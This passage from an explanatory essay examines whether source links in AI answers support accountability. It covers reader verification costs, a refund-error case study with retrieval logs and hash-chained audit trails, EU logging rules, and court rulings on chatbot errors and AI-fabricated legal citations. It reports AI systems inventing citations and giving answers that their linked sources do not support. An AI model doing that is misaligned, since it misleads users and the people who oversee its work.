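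The researchers in both sets had access to the cited sources but may not have opened them. Developers often replace human voters with language models. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested had no access to the sources, yet they favored varied citations by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, about three to four times as much as the researchers did.

### The cost of checking

People have good reasons not to check the links. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a reader would have to read to verify a single fact in an answer, and presents a method that lets the reader ask for evidence for one phrase.

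In an example from the LAQuer paper, an answer about genetically modified food includes a sentence with two claims, each from a different website. Ordinary citations would send the reader to both sites. With LAQuer, the reader can highlight only "They deserve to know what they are eating". A model rewrites the phrase so that it makes sense alone, replacing "they" with "consumers", then searches the sources for the exact words that support the new sentence. If the answer already has citations, the model searches only the cited text.

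The table gives results for long answers to questions. The word counts leave out common words such as "the" and "of". The support columns show how often an automatic checker found that the text supported the fact.

| What the reader starts with | Words per fact | Words with LAQuer | Support | Support with LAQuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents without citations | 4,637 | 38 | 71% | 65% |
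| Citations to whole documents | 2,346 | 42 | 56% | 53% |
| Citations to selected passages | 43 | 17 | 84% | 70% |

LAQuer saves the most reading when readers would otherwise have to go through whole documents. It saves much less when the citations already point to short passages, and it loses more of the support.

The researchers also checked 20 examples by hand for each setting. For answers without citations, the full documents supported 91% of the facts, but LAQuer's extracts supported only 60%. For summaries of several news articles, the figures were 92% and 39%. The extracts often left out context. One covered the "issues" in a confirmation hearing but not that the hearing was for the Supreme Court.

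A reader who gets an inadequate extract still has to search the documents. Based on the automatic scores in the first row, this would happen for 35% of facts, so readers would go through an average of about 38 + 0.35 × 4,637, or roughly 1,660, words per fact. That would save 64% of the reading, compared with 99% if every extract were adequate. This estimate assumes that readers recognise a bad extract. GPT-4o simulated the readers' requests in these tests, so the results don't measure how much time real people would save.

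Carefully checking a whole text is slow, even when the text is short. The doctors in the *Traceable Text* study typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check a 150-word summary and its links against the notes and suggest corrections. They were paid $60 an hour, so each summary typically cost $10 to $25 to check and correct.

The answers that people find most useful may also be the hardest to check. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Worledge and colleagues of outputs ranging from direct quotation to free synthesis. As outputs moved toward synthesis, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, but people took up to three times as long to verify the cited information.

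Some sources also require expertise to understand. In tests from 2023, B and colleagues found that cyber security experts rated links in their field as fully supportive more often than analysts without that background did. The experts may have recognised support that the others missed, or filled gaps in the source from their own knowledge.

### Two readings of the evidence

An optimistic interpretation is that links help motivated people find errors faster, including errors they would otherwise miss. The *Traceable Text* experiment supports this directly, and the researchers' votes suggest that people who know a field can reward good citations and penalise bad ones. The trust experiment and general users' votes offer less direct support for a more pessimistic interpretation, that links give an answer unearned credibility because most people see the citation and never open it.

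The two readings are compatible because they describe different readers. The second seems closer to the truth for the general public, because people rarely open sources and many citations in deployed products don't support their claims. The first is a better guide for tools whose users have a specific question or a professional duty to check. None of these studies measured how many errors people catch in everyday use, without being given a reason to look.

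Low rates of checking matter less for printed footnotes, because a book may have thousands of readers, and one who finds a false reference can warn the rest. A chatbot often writes an answer for one person, and if that person doesn't open the link, probably nobody will.

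## What accountability needs beyond a link to a source

Even a customer who opens the link may not learn who made the mistake. Suppose the shop's assistant again tells a customer they can return headphones within 30 days, and links to the Returns Policy. The real period is 14 days, so the shop refuses a refund on day 20. Several mistakes could have produced this answer and link.

### One wrong answer, four possible faults

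The shop may have cut the return period to 14 days without updating its Returns Policy page, so the assistant accurately repeated outdated information. Or the shop may have updated the page, but the contractor's search system kept an old copy and put that in the prompt. Or the search may have returned the current page, and the model wrote 30 days anyway.

A fourth fault can occur alongside any of these. If an employee must approve each answer before the customer receives it, they may have clicked "approve" without reading it.

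A customer who follows the link that day will find 30 days if the page is wrong and 14 days if the search or the model failed. The link therefore can't distinguish an old copy from a model error, and it contains nothing about the employee. Once the shop corrects the page, it shows 14 days in every case. An investigator needs other records:

| Record | The page is wrong | The search returned an old copy | The model went beyond the page |
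|---|---|---|---|
| Source version: the live page at the time of the answer | 30 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Retrieval log: the text in the prompt | 30 days | 30 days | 14 days |
| Support check: does that text support the answer? | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two records are enough to distinguish the three cases. If the support check ran before the shop sent the answer, a "no" would also prove that the shop sent it despite a warning.

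If the answer included something that wasn't on the page, the prompt and the model version help explain why. The shop's standing instructions to the model may still have contained the sentence "Customers have 30 days to return an item", in which case the shop would be responsible for the error. If the instructions were correct and the errors began on the day the supplier replaced the model, the supplier should explain why.

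The retrieval log shows what the model received, but the model may still have written "30 days" from memory and cited the old copy afterwards. The investigator also needs evidence that the shop had decided on 14 days, because without it nobody can prove the page was wrong. Kroll's requirement that records connect to a system's purposes covers that evidence.

The last record accountability needs is the approver's name. For *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (2025), He and Do interviewed 12 people who develop AI products at a large multinational company. One reported that users of a data management tool wanted the name of the last human reviewer so they could ask that person about anything they didn't understand. In another participant's data tool, however, the coloured dots that mark AI-generated entries disappear when the draft is published.

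The name of the person who approved an answer identifies whom to ask about it, but doesn't prove that they read it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions don't capture many serious failures, which come from breakdowns in how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. The time between opening a draft and approving it would be some evidence of whether the person read it, as would their workload. An employee who must approve 400 drafts in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, and whoever set that target may be more accountable than the employee.

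### Sources that are false, changed or gone

In two of the three cases in the table, the answer passes the support check and is still false, so a better checker wouldn't help. To find the error, someone has to compare the page with something outside it, in this case the shop's decision. Each page in the collection therefore needs an owner who knows what it should contain.

For published research, the outside evidence may arrive years later. A retracted paper still supports every claim that cited it, and the links to it usually still work. In its July 2026 post, Creative Commons reports that participants at a Cambridge workshop wanted AI outputs in scholarly settings to show retractions and expressions of concern.

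Another problem is that the text at a web address can change. Suppose the assistant correctly answers "14 days" in March and the shop extends the period to 30 days in June. A reader who follows the link in July will think the assistant made a mistake. A later edit can also make a wrong answer look right. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where models' data comes from, notes that earlier versions of a data source may become inaccessible. If the page disappears, the reader can't compare the answer with it at all.

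The remedy is to save a dated copy of the text the model received. This is easy for a shop with its own pages, but a research agent may read thousands of pages that belong to other people, and its operator may not have the right to republish them. The operator could instead publish a hash of each page, a short fingerprint calculated from its text. A different hash later would prove the page had changed, though it wouldn't show what the page used to contain.

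### Audit trails

A company that keeps all these records could still edit them after a complaint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a log that makes such edits detectable and combines technical events with the decisions people made about the system.

| Kind of event | Examples | Use in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Fine-tuning, evaluation results | Did anyone test the assistant on questions about returns? |
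| Deployment | A release, a change to the prompt template or search settings | Did the settings change just before the wrong answer? |
| Operation | Details of requests and responses, triggered safety filters, incidents | When did the assistant answer, and when did the shop learn of the error? |
| Governance | Approvals, waivers, attestations | Who released the assistant, and on what conditions? |

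A waiver is permission to skip a normal control, within stated limits. An attestation is a formal statement by a named person, for example that the evaluation is complete. Each governance entry records who made the decision, why, and what the decision applies to.

The log links its entries through their hashes. If *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and *H* is the function that calculates a hash, then:

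*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Each log entry's hash depends on the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses a fixed word in place of a previous hash. If someone later changes entry 40, its content no longer matches its hash. Replacing that hash creates a mismatch at entry 41, and replacing each later hash moves the mismatch to the next entry, until the end of the log. An auditor can recalculate the chain and find the first mismatch.

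Checking a simple hash chain doesn't quite confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, though the paper says it does. Someone who controls the whole file can change entry 40 and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes. The paper's options for stronger protection, including digital signatures and timestamps from an outside service, address this. For instance, if the shop sent its latest hash to an outside body every night, it could no longer rewrite the previous day's entries unnoticed.

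The design also helps when several companies share a system. The model supplier may refuse to show the shop its internal logs, but it can publish a signed reference to a log entry, with the model version and a few other details. An auditor can then confirm that the shop's records and the supplier's refer to the same model.

In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a customer follows a bank chatbot's advice about a mortgage and later learns that the product is unsuitable. The log would show which model and instructions were active and who had approved them. The bank would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer received bad advice, because the log records the order of events but not their causes.

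To protect privacy, the paper's trial software records even less about a single answer. It stores hashes of the request and response, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a customer's saved copy is genuine if every character matches, but it can't recover an answer that nobody saved. The trial software shows that developers can add such a log with little work. The paper leaves to future research whether audit trails change how companies behave.

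### Grades of traceability

Organisations could also state how complete their records are. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* defines five grades for a document or any part of it:

| Grade | What is available |
|---|---|
| T0 | No record of how the text came about |
| T1 | Informal notes, too incomplete to reconstruct the process |
| T2 | Prompts, excerpts or parts of the conversation with the model |
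| T3 | Full logs, the model's name or version, and intermediate drafts |
| T4 | Records that outsiders can verify, such as signed metadata or a trusted third party's copy |

The shop would need roughly T3 to work out what went wrong, and a customer who doubted the shop's honesty would want T4. But none of the definitions mentions cited sources, so a shop could arguably claim T3 without having saved the old Returns Policy. The paper's self-assigned grade is T2.

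It warns against confusing traceability with truthfulness, so its scheme grades human review separately, from E0 for none to E4 for independent or multi-stage validation. The mistaken refund answer could be T4 and E0, fully documented but not read by anyone before it went out. A carefully checked answer with no surviving records would be T0 and E4. That answer is more likely to be correct, but if it is wrong, nobody can reconstruct how the mistake happened.

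The paper acknowledges that more detailed grading could also make the scheme look more precise than it is, because people may apply neighbouring grades inconsistently.

### Credit for the people behind the sources

Links also matter to the people whose work an answer uses. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of copyright licences, published the brief *Attribution & AI Outputs* in March 2026. It gives the example of an AI summary that combines facts from several news articles without naming them. Readers can't easily verify the facts, and the news organisations lose credit, which can make it harder for them to pay for good reporting. The brief also mentions research suggesting that creators sometimes value credit more than payment.

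The argument that links give creators credit is stronger than the argument that links bring them income. A link can bring a newspaper advertising or subscription income only if people click it, and most readers of AI summaries don't. In its July post, Creative Commons accepts that creators can receive attribution and still lose the visitors who paid for their work.

A wrong citation can harm the source it credits. A newspaper cited for a claim it never made may get the blame for it, so publishers have their own interest in whether the source supports the claim.

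The March brief describes limits on attribution. A system that fetches an article can easily link to it, but what the model adds from its training has no such link. The same fact may appear in many training documents, and it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one of them. Even a developer who knows a page's address may not know whom to credit, since one page can contain an article, readers' comments and a third party's photographs. A list of millions of addresses would be of little use to most readers. Creative Commons also warns that impractical requirements could deter people from legitimate reuse.

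Regulators have begun to require some attribution. According to the Creative Commons post, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google in June 2026 to take steps to attribute search content clearly and accurately, and to publish an explanation of its methods.

### What EU law requires companies to record

The EU's AI Act has a rule on traceability, but it concerns the operation of systems rather than the sources of their answers. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

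- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market;
- monitoring of the system's operation by the organisation that uses it.

Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The database is like the source in the refund case, and the verifiers are like the named approver.

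For every other high-risk system, Article 12 requires logs that provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". It doesn't require a system to cite sources, connect a sentence to a document or save the text it retrieved. A regulator could argue that a retrieval-based system isn't properly traceable without a retrieval log, but Article 12 doesn't settle the question.

Many systems that cite sources also fall outside the high-risk category, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An assistant that answers questions about refunds doesn't obviously belong to any of these areas.

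The logging duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as in hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
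| High-risk and intended for use by public authorities, if already on the market | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards by then.

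The law's transparency duties were not part of this delay and have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. They include marking AI-generated content, which shows readers that a machine produced a text but not what the text is based on.

The amendment may do more for accountability through the powers it gives the EU's AI Office. The office can demand explanations, order a company to keep data and documents, inspect its premises and impose fines, which makes it close to what Bovens means by a forum. Its remit covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A shop that builds an assistant on another company's model would normally deal with national authorities instead. The office's powers enforce the AI Act, so they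 don't create a duty to cite sources where the Act has none.

### Who has had to pay

Courts and tribunals have already decided who pays for some wrong answers, without waiting for rules on logging. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is very close to the refund case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip.

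Moffatt booked two flights, applied within the 90 days and didn't get the refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't, and Air Canada didn't explain why they should have to compare the two. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

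The tribunal reached this result without any of the records in the refund table. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish why the answer was wrong. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer. The airline supplied a screenshot of part of a page, and the tribunal had to infer that the link led to that page.

A customer may therefore need much less evidence than an investigator, because the company is responsible to the customer whichever internal fault caused the error. Detailed records matter more afterwards, when the company has to fix the fault or recover its loss from a contractor. They can also help a company defend itself. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't submit them to the tribunal, which rejected that defence for lack of proof. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and a company with stronger evidence or clearer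 warnings might do better.

Courts have also held lawyers personally accountable for filing invented citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 AI-related cases in US federal courts in the first three months of 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that US courts imposed at least $145,000 in penalties for fabricated citations in the same period. The penalties aren't always financial. In May, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

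These courts don't need to know which model invented a case or why. Lawyers owe courts a duty of candour, and the Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains that lawyers' separate duty to represent clients competently includes understanding the risks of the technology. A judge or opponent can also easily check whether a case exists by searching for it, but it takes longer to discover that a real case doesn't support the lawyer's argument.

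Lawyers who approve a document without reading it have faced mixed consequences. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not fine the third, the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. He was still answerable for the brief under the court's rules, but the judge considered the circumstances when deciding the penalty.

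### Who should do the checking

One objection to source links is that they give companies an excuse. Air Canada's employee pointed to the link when replying to someone who had believed the answer beside it. If that excuse worked, every customer would have to check an answer that the company could check once. If 1,000 customers each spend two minutes comparing the same answer with the same page, they spend more than 33 hours on a check that one employee could finish in two minutes. Customers are also less able to find the fault, since they can't see the prompt or the copy of the page that the search returned.

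Fuller records don't necessarily solve this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* points out that audit trails move the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to developers and the companies that use their systems, which raises the question of who controls access to the logs. If only the company can read a detailed log, the log helps the company much more than its customers.

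Outsiders usually need links to contest an output's claims about the world. Someone who reads that a drug trial found no benefit can't dispute the summary without knowing which trial it refers to. Links are less necessary for contesting promises. Moffatt won against Air Canada with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the link in that answer helped only the airline.

The tribunal's own decision lists the parts of each fare, so an outsider can check the sums. The two tickets cost $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36. The reduced fare for the first flight adds up to $464.23, but the decision gives $474.23. Moffatt should therefore have received $20 more in damages. If the tribunal had published only the final amount, nobody outside the case could have found these errors.

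The objection is strongest when the reader also bears the loss for failing to check, but courts can place that loss on someone else. The tribunal let Moffatt rely on the answer despite the link. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. The order shifted the cost of checking back to the lawyer who had made it necessary.

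Courts expect more from professional readers. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, which the ABA Journal describes, a court in Minneapolis found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked his opponent's citations, which turned out to be invented. The court held that lawyers' duty to respond to each other's arguments includes a basic check of the cases cited. It did not sanction the lawyer, because he hadn't cited any invented cases himself.
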